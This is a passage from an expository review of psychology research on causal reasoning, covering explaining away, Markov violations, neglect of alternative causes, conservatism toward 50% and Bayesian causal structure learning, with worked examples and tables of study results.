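Social psychologists studied a similar idea, which they call discounting, long before anyone compared people with causal Bayes nets. In 1972 Harold Kelley proposed that people see less need for one explanation of an event once they know of another. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give the example of authors who blame a manuscript's rejection on a biased reviewer and so avoid doubting its quality. They point out that researchers have used "discounting" for several judgements. Someone may doubt that a cause was present, accept that it was present but think it contributed less, or decide that it is a weak cause in general. Explaining away concerns only whether the cause was present.

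Some of the older evidence also depends on how researchers asked the question. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a 1998 review by John McClure, who objected to studies that used a single scale with "person" at one end and "situation" at the other. On such a scale, giving more credit to one cause means giving less to the other.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer also distinguish a fall in a cause's probability to its base rate from a fall below it, and call only the second "discounting". If the causes are independent and combine by noisy-OR, a fall below the base rate is always an error. The virus never makes a fever less likely, so a feverish patient with the bacterium must be at least as likely as the average patient to have the virus.

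Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, asked participants whether a cause had influenced an event, not whether it was present. Participants thought the cause just as likely to have had an influence when they learned that a second possible cause was present. They lowered their estimates only when they learned that the second cause had definitely influenced the event. With causes as strong as those in the clinic example, however, most of the drop should come from learning that the second cause is present. The probability that the virus helped to produce a patient's fever should fall from .50 to .28 when a test finds the bacterium, and only a little further, to .24, if the doctor could show that the bacterium produced fever in this patient.

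For years psychologists disagreed about whether people discount too little, too much or about right, with no agreed standard for the correct amount. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick derived one from the laws of probability. The correct amount depends on the base rates of the causes, how reliably each one produces the effect, whether they occur independently, and how many there are. In the table, these factors are changed one at a time for the clinic example.

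| Clinic | Virus, given fever without the bacterium | Virus, given fever with the bacterium | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | .78 | .34 | 44 |
| Each germ infects 70% of patients, not 30% | .95 | .73 | 22 |
| Each germ has strength .4, not .8 | .66 | .39 | 28 |
| A third germ of the same kind exists, and nobody has tested for it | .54 | .33 | 21 |
| 60% of patients with one germ also have the other | .63 | .64 | −1 |

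In the last row, finding the bacterium is evidence against the virus because the bacterium accounts for the fever, but it is also evidence for the virus because the two germs tend to occur together. These effects cancel out. If the germs were even more closely linked, finding one should make the other more likely, which is called augmentation.

Morris and Larrick concluded that most, but not all, sets of beliefs about causes imply some discounting. In two studies they also asked participants what they assumed about the causes, and the participants' inferences largely made sense given those assumptions. Weak discounting is therefore not an error in itself.

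### How much people explain away

The correct size of explaining away is clearest when participants learned the probabilities from cases, and Derringer and Rottman collected several such results. In two experiments by Rottman and Hastie, estimates for a cause should have been 40 and 67 points lower when the other cause was present than when it was absent, but the average differences were −1 and 17 points. Derringer and Rottman's own participants, who learned about microbes, should have shown differences of 35 and 46 points but showed 9 and 3, neither statistically significant. Rehder and Waldmann also found a shortfall in 2017.

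An average near zero can hide extreme individual answers. In the set of microbes where the correct difference was 46, the probability of one cause given the effect and the other cause was only .17. Participants' answers to this question clustered at both ends of the scale, so some people explained away almost completely while others were nearly sure that both causes were present. Derringer and Rottman also cite earlier studies in which the average was significantly in the wrong direction.

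Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, 2020) suggest that the correct change is sometimes too small for people to notice. They use "augmentation" for the correct rise in one cause's probability when another is ruled out, not for the error. Their participants read about islands where three kinds of mosquito carry Ling fever. For each kind, a resident has a 70% chance each month of being bitten by an infected mosquito. A Reb bite transmits the disease 90% of the time, a Mar bite 50% and a Murb bite 10%, and nothing else causes it. Most people with the fever get a purple rash. On each trial, participants learned something about a person's illness, then whether the person had been bitten by one kind of mosquito. They said only whether this made a bite from another kind more likely, less likely or equally likely.

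High base rates make the correct changes in probability unequal. A person with Ling fever has an 85% chance of having had a Reb bite. Learning of a Mar bite lowers this only to 81%, but ruling out a Mar bite raises it to 97%. The table gives participants' answers for five of the eight conditions, calculated from the published statistics for the 37 participants whose data the researchers kept.

| Known about the illness | News about one bite | Correct change in the other, in points | Said "lower" | Said "same" | Said "higher" |
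|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Bitten | −4 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Fever | Not bitten | +16 | 1% | 32% | 66% |
| No fever | Bitten | 0 | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| No fever | Not bitten | 0 | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| No rash | Bitten | +4 | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Two thirds of the answers were right when the correct change was 16 points, but only about a third, no better than chance, when it was 4. Cruz and colleagues calculate that in networks like theirs, learning about a second cause should rarely change the estimate by more than 20 points. The correct change is small when background causes are common or the causes themselves are weak. Small changes may well explain some of the failures in the literature, but they can't explain Rottman and Hastie's results, where the two estimates should have been 40 or 67 points apart.

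The rows without fever test whether participants thought the causes act independently. Under noisy-OR, each cause independently produces the effect or fails to, so once the effect is known to be absent, learning about one cause should not change the probability of the other. In the clinic, a patient without a fever has a .08 probability of having the virus whether or not the bacterium is present. If the causes reinforced each other, so that two bites together were more dangerous than their separate strengths imply, a person who stayed healthy after one bite would be less likely to have had another. Half the answers about a healthy person who had been bitten were "same", as independence requires, and 42% were "lower", as reinforcement would imply.

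Cruz and colleagues take this as a sign that some people don't assume independence unless told to. If those people think causes reinforce each other, they would be right to explain away less than noisy-OR requires. Participants also answered practice questions about the probability of both bites occurring and of at least one occurring. Their answers fitted independence no more often than expected by chance. That is weaker evidence, because a person can believe that two events are independent without knowing to multiply their probabilities.

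Neither assumption explains the last row. Without a rash, the person probably has no fever, but learning of one bite makes a fever more likely again, which makes the other bite more likely too. Only 7% of answers were correct, and more than half were in the opposite direction. Cruz and colleagues compare this to the trouble people have with double negatives, and say the result needs to be replicated.

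Some of the same lopsidedness appears in a study of 48 New York University students by Fernbach and Rehder (2013), *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*. The students learned about invented categories in which two features each cause a third. They rated how likely one cause was, on a scale from 0 to 20, given the effect and some information about the other cause. The average rating was 14.9 when the other cause was absent and 12.8 when it was present, a gap of about 10 points out of 100. The network gives a gap of about 22 points if two thirds of the category have each cause, as Fernbach and Rehder assumed. All of the students' gap came from ruling the other cause out, since their ratings were no lower when it was present than when they were told its state was unknown. The correct drop from unknown to present is only about 5 points, so these students may also have missed a change too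 small to notice.

### Neglecting other causes when predicting

Explaining away requires people to reason from an effect back to its causes. When they reason forwards, from a cause to its effect, they tend to leave out the other causes altogether. If a cause has strength w, and the effect occurs with probability a when that cause is absent, noisy-OR gives

P(effect | cause) = w + a − w × a.

In the clinic example, someone who forgot that dust and soap can also cause the cough would answer .80 instead of .82, a small error. But when the cause is weak (w = .4) and the alternatives are strong (a = .75), the correct answer is .85, and someone who answers with w alone is 45 percentage points too low.

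Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, tested this with everyday examples. A baby can hardly be born addicted to a drug unless its mother is, but it can inherit dark skin from either parent. They wrote 20 pairs of this kind, one with weak alternative causes and one with strong ones. The 180 participants estimated, for various pairs, the base rate of the cause, its strength, how likely the effect was without it, and the two conditional probabilities: effect given cause, and cause given effect. Each person answered only one question about each example, so Fernbach and Darlow combined different people's estimates at random, many thousands of times, to calculate what the answers should be. For diagnosis, with c as the base rate of the cause, the formula is

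P(cause | effect) = 1 − (1 − c) × a / (c × w + a − c × w × a).

The fraction is the probability that the effect occurred without the cause.

| | Prediction: answer | Prediction: calculated | Diagnosis: answer | Diagnosis: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak alternatives | 69.6 | 77 | 81.7 | 79 |
| Strong alternatives | 75.3 | 85 | 58.5 | 61 |

Diagnoses were close to the calculated values. Predictions were too low and, on average, did not differ from participants' estimates of w. Fernbach and Darlow found that the full formula explained the predictions no better than w alone.

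Fernbach and Darlow tested whether participants had taken a question about a drug-addicted mother, "how likely is it that her baby is drug-addicted?", to mean "how likely is it that her addiction causes the baby's?" When they explicitly mentioned an alternative cause, estimates of the strength of the mother's addiction as a cause stayed the same but predictions rose. So people distinguish the two questions, but they don't think of alternative causes without a reminder.

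Experts also seem to neglect alternative causes when they predict an effect from its cause. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, questioned 265 mental health practitioners who were attending a training course. One group judged how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic, and the next day judged it again for a patient known to have no other condition that could cause lethargy. The second estimate should be lower, but the averages were 6.9 and 6.8 on a ten-point scale. Another group judged how likely a patient with lethargy was to have depression. Their average rose from 5.9 to 6.7 when other conditions were ruled out, as it should.

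Neglecting alternative causes can even lead people to think an outcome less likely after they see weak evidence for it. Fernbach and Rehder describe a 2011 study by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman about the 2010 US midterm elections. Some participants learned that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate, which is weak evidence that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives. These participants were less willing to bet on a Republican win than people who had no evidence. Thinking about one weak cause seems to have made them overlook stronger ones.

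In everyday examples people have to remember the other causes, so forgetting could fully explain why they neglect them. Fernbach and Rehder removed the need to remember in their first experiment by keeping a diagram of the causes in front of the participants throughout. The 96 students learned that one feature of an invented category produces another with a strength of 40% or 80%, and that other causes produce the same effect in 25% or 75% of cases without it. Predictions rose with the strength of the named cause, from 13.4 to 17.3 out of 20, but didn't depend on the strength of the others. With the weaker named cause, the correct prediction is 55% when the other causes are weak and 85% when they are strong. The students had understood the information about the other causes, since they used it when the named cause was absent and when they estimated how common the effect was overall.

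An average of 13.4 out of 20 is well above 40%, so these students were not simply answering w. The ends of the scale were labelled "sure that it doesn't" and "sure that it does", so it is risky to read the numbers as probabilities. A third experiment gives better evidence that people leave out alternative causes. With a named cause of strength 60%, the average prediction was 12.4 when the other cause was known to be absent, and only marginally higher when its state was unknown. The average rose to 17.8 when the other cause was known to be present, and only in that condition did the other cause's strength affect predictions. People can take a second cause into account when they know it is present, but they have trouble when they must multiply its strength by the chance that it is present.

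Both research teams suggest that people consider alternative causes when they diagnose because ignoring them would cause too large an error. A prediction that ignores alternatives is never wrong by more than 1 − w, which is small when the cause's strength, w, is high. A diagnosis that ignored them would always be 100%, because without other causes the effect could only have come from this one. But people in Fernbach and Rehder's first experiment still gave alternatives too little weight. Strong alternatives lowered their diagnoses by 1.2 points out of 20, or 6 out of 100, while the network gives a drop of about 14 out of 100 with the base rate that Fernbach and Rehder assumed.

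### The same statistics with a different causal story

People in these experiments had to combine several numbers, but Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian Inference*, gave students in Toulouse statistics that almost answered the question directly. In one example, students learned that sleep quality, muscle tone and magnesium level are all high in 40% of people, all low in 40%, and mixed in the other 20%. They estimated the probability that a woman called Mary, who sleeps well, has good muscle tone, without being told her magnesium level. If all the mixed combinations are equally common, the answer is 87%.

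The causal story varied. Magnesium might improve both sleep and muscle tone (a common cause), or good sleep might raise magnesium, which improves muscle tone (a predictive chain), or the chain might run the other way, so that Mary's sleep is a sign of her muscle tone (a diagnostic chain). Across experiments with 144, 180 and 120 students, estimates were highest for predictive chains, lower for diagnostic chains and lowest for common causes. They were also higher when one variable caused the other directly. Most averages were between 50% and 60%, far below 87%. In the third experiment students saw individual cases, and it made no difference whether they saw 5 or 60.

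No causal Bayes net with generative links can produce this order if the numbers on the links are the same in each story. Bes and colleagues prove that the common-cause answer must then lie between the answers for the two chains, whatever the base rates. With the figures about Mary, all three answers are 77%. This is lower than 87% because sleep and muscle tone are more closely related in the data than a link through magnesium alone would allow. It is therefore debatable whether the correct answer is 77% or 87%, but the students' estimates were lower than either.

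Bes and colleagues conclude that people base their judgements on a causal explanation and ignore the statistics behind it once they have one. On this account, an event that needs two mechanisms, one from magnesium to sleep and another from magnesium to muscle tone, is harder to explain than one that follows along a single path. This may be true of some people. When the researchers grouped participants in the first experiment by their patterns of answers, 58 of the 144 rated the common cause lowest, as the account predicts. Another 57 gave much the same estimate for all three stories. The other 29 rated predictive chains highest and diagnostic chains lowest, which a causal Bayes net allows if those participants thought predictive links were stronger. Participants might also have assumed that the links differed in strength between stories, but Bes and colleagues think this unlikely because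 the pattern held across many topics.

### The rich-get-richer principle

Under Rehder and Waldmann's rich-get-richer principle, weak explaining away and Markov violations are the same error, because the presence of a second cause always pushes people's estimate of the first upwards. This produces a positive Markov violation when the estimate should stay the same, and weakens explaining away when it should fall.

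| Network and what is known | Correct effect of learning that another variable is present | Effect if the rich get richer |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, cause known | None on the other effect | Raises it |
| Chain, middle variable known | None on the variable at the other end | Raises it |
| Common effect, effect unknown | None on the other cause | Raises it |
| Common effect, effect present | Lowers the other cause | Lowers it too little, leaves it unchanged or raises it |
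| Common effect, effect absent | None on the other cause, under noisy-OR | Raises it |

The principle fits the associative reasoning that Rehder found in some participants. If they take "the virus causes fever" to mean only that the two go together, then a bacterium that goes with fever also goes with the virus, and the difference between a common cause and a common effect disappears. Derringer and Rottman add that people treat states as going together when they believe those states are causally related, whether the states are "high", "low" or "present". Their participants, who had learned these relations only from cases, made both errors.

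The evidence for the principle is good for common causes and chains, and for common effects when the effect is present. It is mixed when the effect is unknown, and the principle does badly when the effect is absent. Cruz and colleagues told participants that a healthy person had been bitten by one kind of mosquito. By the principle, participants should have thought another bite more likely, but only 8% of answers were in that direction, and 42% were in the opposite direction. In Rehder's 2014 experiments, people tended to treat the two causes as unrelated when the effect was absent, which is correct.

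The neglect of alternative causes in prediction is a separate error from weak explaining away. The rich-get-richer principle concerns variables that people know to be present, whereas people mostly don't know the state of the causes they neglect. The principle also predicts the direction of an error but not its size. When the effect is present, the principle is equally consistent with people slightly lowering, not changing or raising their estimate of one cause's probability after learning that another is present.

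## Judgements after seeing data, and the pull toward 50%

When an experiment describes a causal network only in words, participants can reasonably doubt the description. Someone who reads that the virus inflames the airways and that the inflammation causes the cough may suspect that the virus also causes coughing in some other way, and would then be right to treat the virus as relevant. Verbal descriptions also tend to omit how strong the causes are, which leaves the correct amount of explaining away unclear. Rottman and Hastie point out that showing participants individual cases can solve both problems. Anyone who sees enough patients can check whether the virus makes a difference among those with inflamed airways. The researcher can calculate the correct answer to every question from the same patients, and so measure how far an answer is off as well as whether it moves in the right direction.

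### Thirty-two cases and a bonus for accuracy

In Rottman and Hastie's first study, 51 undergraduates at the University of Chicago each learned a chain, a common-cause network and a common-effect network. The variables were physiological, such as serotonin, epinephrine and dopamine levels, and could be high or low. For each network, students saw a diagram of the arrows and then data on 32 healthy people, one person at a time. Afterwards they estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one variable, given information about the other variables. They earned eight cents for every answer that was as close to the correct one as the scale allowed.

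In the chain and the common-cause network, an effect was high in 75% of cases when its cause was high and in 25% when its cause was low. In the common-effect network, each cause was high in half of the people and had a strength of .5. There were no background causes, so the effect was high only when at least one cause was high.

| Network | What students estimated | Correct | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
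| Chain | One end, given the middle high and the other end high | .75 | .78 |
| Chain | One end, given the middle high and the other end low | .75 | .59 |
| Common cause | One effect, given the cause high and the other effect high | .75 | .77 |
| Common cause | One effect, given the cause high and the other effect low | .75 | .65 |
| Common effect | One cause, given the other cause high | .50 | .52 |
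| Common effect | One cause, given the other cause low | .50 | .51 |
| Common effect | One cause, given the effect high and the other cause low | 1.00 | .69 |
| Common effect | One cause, given the effect high | .71 | .59 |
| Common effect | One cause, given the effect high and the other cause high | .60 | .70 |

Both errors persisted despite the experience and the money. In the chain and the common-cause network, students' judgements were nearly right when the two known facts agreed and much too low when they conflicted. Students respected the Markov condition only in the common-effect network with the effect unknown. When the effect was high, they did not explain away at all. If one cause is low and the effect is high, the other cause has to be high, as it was in all four such people the students had seen. The correct answer was therefore 20 out of 20, but students' average answer was about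 14.

The tendency was common. Of the 51 students, 44 gave higher estimates on average when the irrelevant variable was high. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them individually, where chance would produce one or two. In Rehder's experiments with pairs of economies, by contrast, about a quarter of the participants made most of the associative errors.

Some of the correct answers rest on very few cases, and a careful learner might hesitate to say 75% after seeing three out of four. Laplace's rule of succession allows for this by adding one imaginary case of each kind before calculating the proportion. For the chain, the rule gives 67% when the facts conflict (three of four cases are high) and 71% when they agree (nine of 12). A learner who followed it would commit a Markov violation of 5 points, but the students' violation was 19. The rule would also reduce the correct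 amount of explaining away from 40 points to 25, but the students showed none. Caution about small samples therefore explains only a little of the students' errors. Rottman and Hastie also ran a version with more extreme probabilities. Students' answers followed the new numbers, so they had been paying attention to the cases. They explained away more than before, but still too little.

"High" and "low" are coarse labels, though. A student told that the middle variable is high and the last one low may suspect that the middle one is only just high, and so give a lower estimate of the first. In a second study, Rottman and Hastie gave 50 students values from 0 to 100 instead. The irrelevant variable no longer had a reliable influence in the chain, but it did in the common-cause network. With the cause held constant, estimates of one effect rose by between 0.6 and 3.1 points for every 10 points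 on the other, when they should not have changed. Students also treated the two causes of an effect as related when they didn't know the effect's value, a mistake that the students given "high" and "low" had not made.

Quantities did make explaining away easier. If a child's IQ were the average of its parents' IQs, a child with an IQ of 100 and a mother with 120 would have a father with 80, and the higher the mother's IQ, the lower the father's would have to be. Students seem to have grasped something like this. With the effect held constant, their estimates of one cause fell by between 1.4 and 4.2 points for every 10 points the other cause rose. The correct fall was 8 points, and only five of the 50 students lowered their estimates by that much.

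### A correct description can make judgements worse

Rottman and Hastie's students had both the cases and a diagram of the causal arrows. In *Failures of Explaining Away and Screening Off in Described Versus Experienced Causal Learning Scenarios* (2017), Rehder and Waldmann ran two experiments with 144 students each. Some students read a description of the causal network, some saw only data, and some got both. The data for the common-effect network were 27 cases.

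| Cause A | Cause B | Cases | Cases with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 3 | 3 |
| present | absent | 6 | 5 |
| absent | present | 6 | 5 |
| absent | absent | 12 | 1 |

The effect occurs in 14 cases, and eight of these have cause A, so the probability of A given the effect is .57. Six of the 14 cases lack B, and five of those have A, which gives .83. The other eight have B, and three of those have A, which gives .375. Explaining away should therefore make the estimate 46 points lower when B is present than when it is absent. When the effect is unknown, A occurs in three of the nine cases with B and six of the 18 without it, so the probability of A is .33 either way.

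Students who had the description as well as the data made worse judgements than those who had only the data, even though the two agreed and reasoning correctly from the arrows would have given the same answers as counting rows. Derringer and Rottman report that students explained away by about 15 points in one condition and 25 in another. The 25 points presumably belong to the students who saw only data, since they were the most accurate, as does a Markov violation of 6 points rather than 15. Even these students made both kinds of error.

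Rehder and Waldmann's explanation is that people given a causal story apply the rich-get-richer principle, and that the data don't fully correct this bias. This fits Rottman and Hastie's results, since their students could see the arrows and made large errors. It is also consistent with Bes, Sloman and colleagues' finding that people gave different estimates from the same statistics when they were given different causal stories.

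But the description can't be the only source of the errors, because people also made them in Derringer and Rottman's microbe study, where they had no causal story. Derringer and Rottman assigned the microbes' features at random, so that nobody could do well or badly just by matching things that looked alike. The errors in that study must have arisen while people were learning from the cases or recalling them.

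The data-only groups also provide limited evidence about causal reasoning, because a person who remembers the cases and counts them can answer every question correctly without any idea of what causes what. The students might have done better without the arrows only because they counted more and reasoned less about causes.

### Answering against the clock

If these errors came from hasty first impressions that people correct when they have time, deadlines should make the errors larger. Rehder had found no such effect with a 14-second limit, but those participants were comparing two economies, an unusual and rather complicated task. Kolvoort and colleagues asked for ordinary probability estimates and set tighter time limits.

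Their participants learned all three basic networks, one each about weather, society and the economy. For each network, they read a description, saw a diagram and then viewed the same mixture of 32 cases that Rottman and Hastie had used, sorted onto eight screens, one for each combination of values. A network of three variables allows 27 questions, because any of the three can be the one to estimate and each of the other two can be normal, unusual or unknown. Participants answered all 27 for each network three times, with deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds, which made 243 questions in all. They answered by pushing a joystick toward a point on an arc marked from 0% to 100%, while a shrinking bar showed the time left.

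Kolvoort and colleagues excluded 15 of the 41 people who took part in the Amsterdam laboratory because their average error was more than 18 points. They had chosen this cutoff in advance because someone who answered 50% to everything would have an average error of 18. The deadlines worked as intended for the rest, who answered faster when they had less time and had average errors of 14.5 points with 6 seconds, 13.8 with 9 and 12.6 with 20.

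Deadlines didn't change Markov violations. In the chain and the common-cause network, the data were more than a hundred times as probable if the deadline had no effect on the violations as if it had one. Deadlines didn't affect explaining away either, but this is less informative because there was so little explaining away for them to reduce. Learning that the other cause was absent should have raised estimates by 28.6 points but raised them by only 0.5. Learning that it was present should have lowered them by 11.4 points, but they rose by 4.9.

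A second, online experiment repeated the design and added a confidence rating for each answer. The same rule excluded 20 of the 37 participants. The deadlines again affected neither error. Markov violations appeared reliably only when the middle variable was present.

People's answers did fall closer to 50% under the shortest deadline, but the evidence for this effect is weak. Kolvoort and colleagues measured it on questions where the two known facts conflicted or one was missing. In the first experiment, answers with the 6-second deadline were 6.4 points closer to 50% than they should have been, compared with about 5 points for the longer deadlines. A second statistical test on the same data favoured no difference between the deadlines, and the online experiment found none.

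Time had a clearer effect within each deadline. The longer people took over a question, the closer their answers were to 50%, especially when the deadline was short. Confidence was more strongly related to conservatism than either the deadline or the time taken. A confidence rating one standard deviation higher went with an answer about 3.5 points less conservative. Kolvoort and colleagues conclude that conservatism has a different source from Markov violations and weak explaining away, because time and confidence affect conservatism but not the other two errors.

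The results are harder to generalise because the two experiments excluded 35 of 78 participants for doing no better than someone answering 50% throughout. Kolvoort and colleagues think these participants had not understood or followed the instructions. If some of them were just very unsure, the pull toward 50% is stronger among people in general than these figures suggest.

### Conservative judgement since the 1960s

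Psychologists knew about this pull long before they began using causal Bayes nets. In the 1960s Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, compared people's revised probabilities with those given by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In his best-known problem, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

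Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of that bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same number. Four more reds than blues make the odds (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this conservatism, and Lawrence Phillips and Edwards published a study of it in 1966. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* (Shengelia and Lagnado, 2021) cites a 1967 review by Peterson and Beach that described people as good intuitive statisticians on the whole. They take account of the relevant factors and revise their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough.

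Edwards used "conservatism" to mean moving too little from the starting probability, while researchers on causal networks usually use it to mean giving an answer too close to 50%. The two meanings coincide in the poker-chip task, because the starting probability is 50%, but they can differ in the clinic example. There the virus has a base rate of .3, and a patient with fever and the bacterium has a .34 probability of also having the virus. Someone who answers .45 is too close to 50% but has moved too far from the base rate.

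In Derringer and Rottman's microbe study, estimates could be weak even on easy questions, where all the known facts point the same way. Participants could earn bonuses for accuracy while they were learning. Their average answers afterwards were as follows.

| What participants estimated | Correct | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, given one of two rare causes | .75 | .76 |
| Effect, given one of two more frequent causes | .77 | .63 |
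| Middle variable of a chain or common cause, given one outer variable | .83 | .70 |
| Outer variable, given the middle one | .83 | .73 |
| Effect, given both of the more frequent causes | .89 | .69 |
| Middle variable, given both outer ones | .95 | .77 |
| Effect, given both of the rare causes | 1.00 | .72 |

The correct answers rise from .75 to 1.00, but the average judgements stay between .63 and .77, so the shortfall is largest where the evidence is strongest. The last row is unfair to the participants, because both rare causes occurred together in only one microbe, and nobody should be certain after one case. This problem affects the rows above it less.

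Averages can exaggerate the pull toward 50%. If the correct answer is 95%, someone who misremembers or slips can answer at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random mistakes alone pull the average toward the middle. Derringer and Rottman's participants also gave answers that bunched at 0%, 50% and 100%. An average of 70% can therefore come from some people who are sure, some who are sure of the opposite and some who say "fifty-fifty", even if nobody thinks the answer is 70%.

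*Models of Variability* avoids this problem by asking each person equivalent questions 20 times. The 29 participants kept for analysis saw no cases, but read that the cause and both its effects each occurred half the time and that the cause produced each effect 75% of the time. Their answers spread widely, with a spike at exactly 50% that random slips would not produce. The spike was smallest when the two known facts agreed and largest when they conflicted, especially for a cause with one effect present and the other absent, where 50% is correct. It also appeared where the correct answer was 80%.

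Practice slightly reduced the pull toward 50%. Participants' average answer rose from 62.6 in the first block of questions to between 67 and 69 in the later four, while the correct answers averaged 77. Most of the improvement came between the first and second blocks, and there was no sign that more practice would have closed the gap.

An answer of 50% can mean that someone thinks the chances are even, or that they have no idea. Kolvoort and colleagues' confidence ratings favour the second reading, because people were least confident in their answers near 50%. Participants answered within half a point of 50% on about 5% of questions, and deadlines did not make this more common. So most of the conservative answers were hedges between 50% and the correct number.

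The spike on conflicting questions may mean that some Markov violations don't reflect mistaken beliefs about causes. The usual test for a violation compares a question where the known facts agree with one where they conflict. Suppose someone knows that the rash is irrelevant to the cough once the doctor has found the virus, but feels uneasy on reading "virus present, rash absent" and moves their answer toward 50%. That person will show a positive Markov violation despite understanding that the rash is irrelevant. Rottman and Hastie's first study fits this pattern, with correct answers when the facts agreed and low ones when they conflicted. Weak explaining away could have the same origin, because the question with the highest correct answer is also the one with conflicting facts.

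Hedging over conflicting facts may add to Markov violations, but it is unlikely to produce most of them. If it did, the violations should be largest in the answers people trusted least, and Kolvoort and colleagues found no such pattern. In one comparison, between estimates with the irrelevant variable absent and estimates with it unknown, the violation was larger when people were confident.

### Evidence in a child abuse case

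People might be more cautious in laboratory tasks about microbes and economies than in real decisions. Shengelia and Lagnado tested this with a scenario based on an English case in which a couple were accused of harming their baby until doctors traced the symptoms to a rare blood disorder. Participants read that parents had brought a young child to hospital with bleeding in the mouth. Among children admitted with this symptom, 1 in 100 had suffered abuse and 1 in 1,000 had the disorder. Participants then received four pieces of evidence, one at a time: bruises, a hospital radiologist's report of fractures, a positive blood test for the disorder, and a second radiologist's opinion that there were no fractures. Abuse and the disorder both commonly cause bruises, but only abuse commonly causes fractures.

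Participants estimated the probability of abuse and of the disorder at the start and after each piece of evidence. At the end they answered questions such as how likely a child with neither problem would be to have bruises. Shengelia and Lagnado used these answers to build a separate causal Bayes net for each participant, then compared the participant's estimates with those implied by their own network. The analysis included 127 people recruited online in the first experiment and 93 in the second.

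People mostly adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by too little for one piece of evidence and too much for another. They responded much too weakly to the bruises, which should have raised their estimates for both causes, since both predict bruising. In the first experiment, the average estimate for the disorder went from 27% to 28%. After the positive blood test it jumped from 16% to 95%, more than the participants' own networks justified, and their estimates for abuse fell too far. This is too much explaining away, whereas most experiments with invented systems find too little.

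Shengelia and Lagnado attribute both errors to zero-sum thinking. If people assume that exactly one of the two causes, abuse or the disorder, must be true, bruises that fit both seem to be evidence for neither, and a positive test for one seems to rule out the other. In the second experiment, participants read before every estimate that both causes could be true, or neither, but they still made the errors. Rottman and Hastie had already suggested that explaining away might be stronger for very rare causes, and that a doctor might think of two rare diseases as mutually exclusive.

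The largest departure came before participants saw any of this evidence. In the first experiment, they put the chance of abuse at 53% on average and the chance of the disorder at 27%, although the story's figures of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, respectively, stayed on the screen. Shengelia and Lagnado treat these estimates as the participants' own prior beliefs and calculate the correct answers from them, which is generous. The estimate for abuse was near the middle of the scale, 52 points above the figure in the story.

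## Learning causal structure: conservative and forgetful updating

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher told participants which variable causes which and then tested their judgements. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out the causal structure for themselves. The standard for this task is a learner who assigns a probability to every possible network and updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each piece of evidence. Compared with this learner, people make too little use of older evidence and keep their current hypothesis about the structure for longer than the evidence warrants. The second tendency, conservative structure learning, differs from giving estimates too close to 50%, because a person can be quite certain of a network and still give it up too slowly.

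### The ideal structure learner

Suppose the doctors at the clinic know that the virus inflames the airways, but not what produces the cough. They consider three networks. In the chain, the inflammation causes the cough. In the common cause, the virus causes the cough and the inflammation plays no part in it. In the full network, both of them cause the cough. Every arrow has a strength of .8, every background rate is .1, and the doctors start by giving each network a probability of one third. After an intervention q with outcome o, the probability of a network g becomes

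P(g | q, o) = P(o | q, g) × P(g) / Σ P(o | q, g′) × P(g′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate networks. A network gains probability if it made the outcome likelier than the others did on average.

The doctors first infect a volunteer, who develops both inflammation and a cough. The chain and the common cause each give this outcome a probability of .82 × .82 = .67. The full network gives it .82 × .964 = .79, because both the virus and the inflammation can cause the cough. These probabilities are close, so the outcome barely distinguishes the networks. Next the doctors infect a second volunteer and give a drug that prevents inflammation, and no cough follows. This has a probability of .9 under the chain but only .18 under the other two. Finally they inflame the airways of an uninfected volunteer, who coughs. The chain and the full network give this a probability of .82, and the common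 cause gives it .1.

| After which test | Chain | Common cause | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .33 | .33 | .33 |
| Virus given: inflammation and cough | .31 | .31 | .37 |
| Virus given, inflammation blocked: no cough | .70 | .14 | .16 |
| Inflammation produced without the virus: cough | .79 | .02 | .19 |

The last row would be the same with the tests in any order, because the ideal learner gives old and new evidence equal weight.

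If no arrows form a loop, there are 25 possible networks with three variables, 543 with four, and 29,281 with five. The ideal learner keeps a probability for each one.

This learner also chooses the next test. The outcome of a test is unknown beforehand, so the learner calculates the test's value by averaging the gains from its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2015), in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, compared three ways of measuring the gain.

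- Information gain is the fall in uncertainty about the whole set of networks. Uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), which is largest when all networks are equally probable and zero when one is certain.
- Probability gain is the rise in the probability of the likeliest network.
- Utility gain is the rise in the score the learner can expect for their best answer. In the 2015 experiments the score was one point for each pair of variables with the right arrow, or rightly without one, so a nearly correct network was worth something.

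The table compares two tests the doctors could have begun with.

| Expected gain | Give the virus | Give the virus and block inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Information (bits) | .10 | .37 |
| Probability | .08 | .24 |
| Utility (points out of 3) | .03 | .18 |

The second test is better on all three measures. Bramley and colleagues call such a test controlled, because it switches one variable on while holding another off. Giving the virus alone is a simple test, and simple tests are the best way to begin, when all 25 networks are still possible.

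The measures can also disagree. Suppose the doctors think the chain is 97% likely and the full network 3% likely. Even if they gave the virus, blocked inflammation and saw a cough, the chain would still be their best answer. The test therefore has no probability gain or utility gain, but it has some information gain, because the result would change how sure they are.

### Three circles and twelve tests

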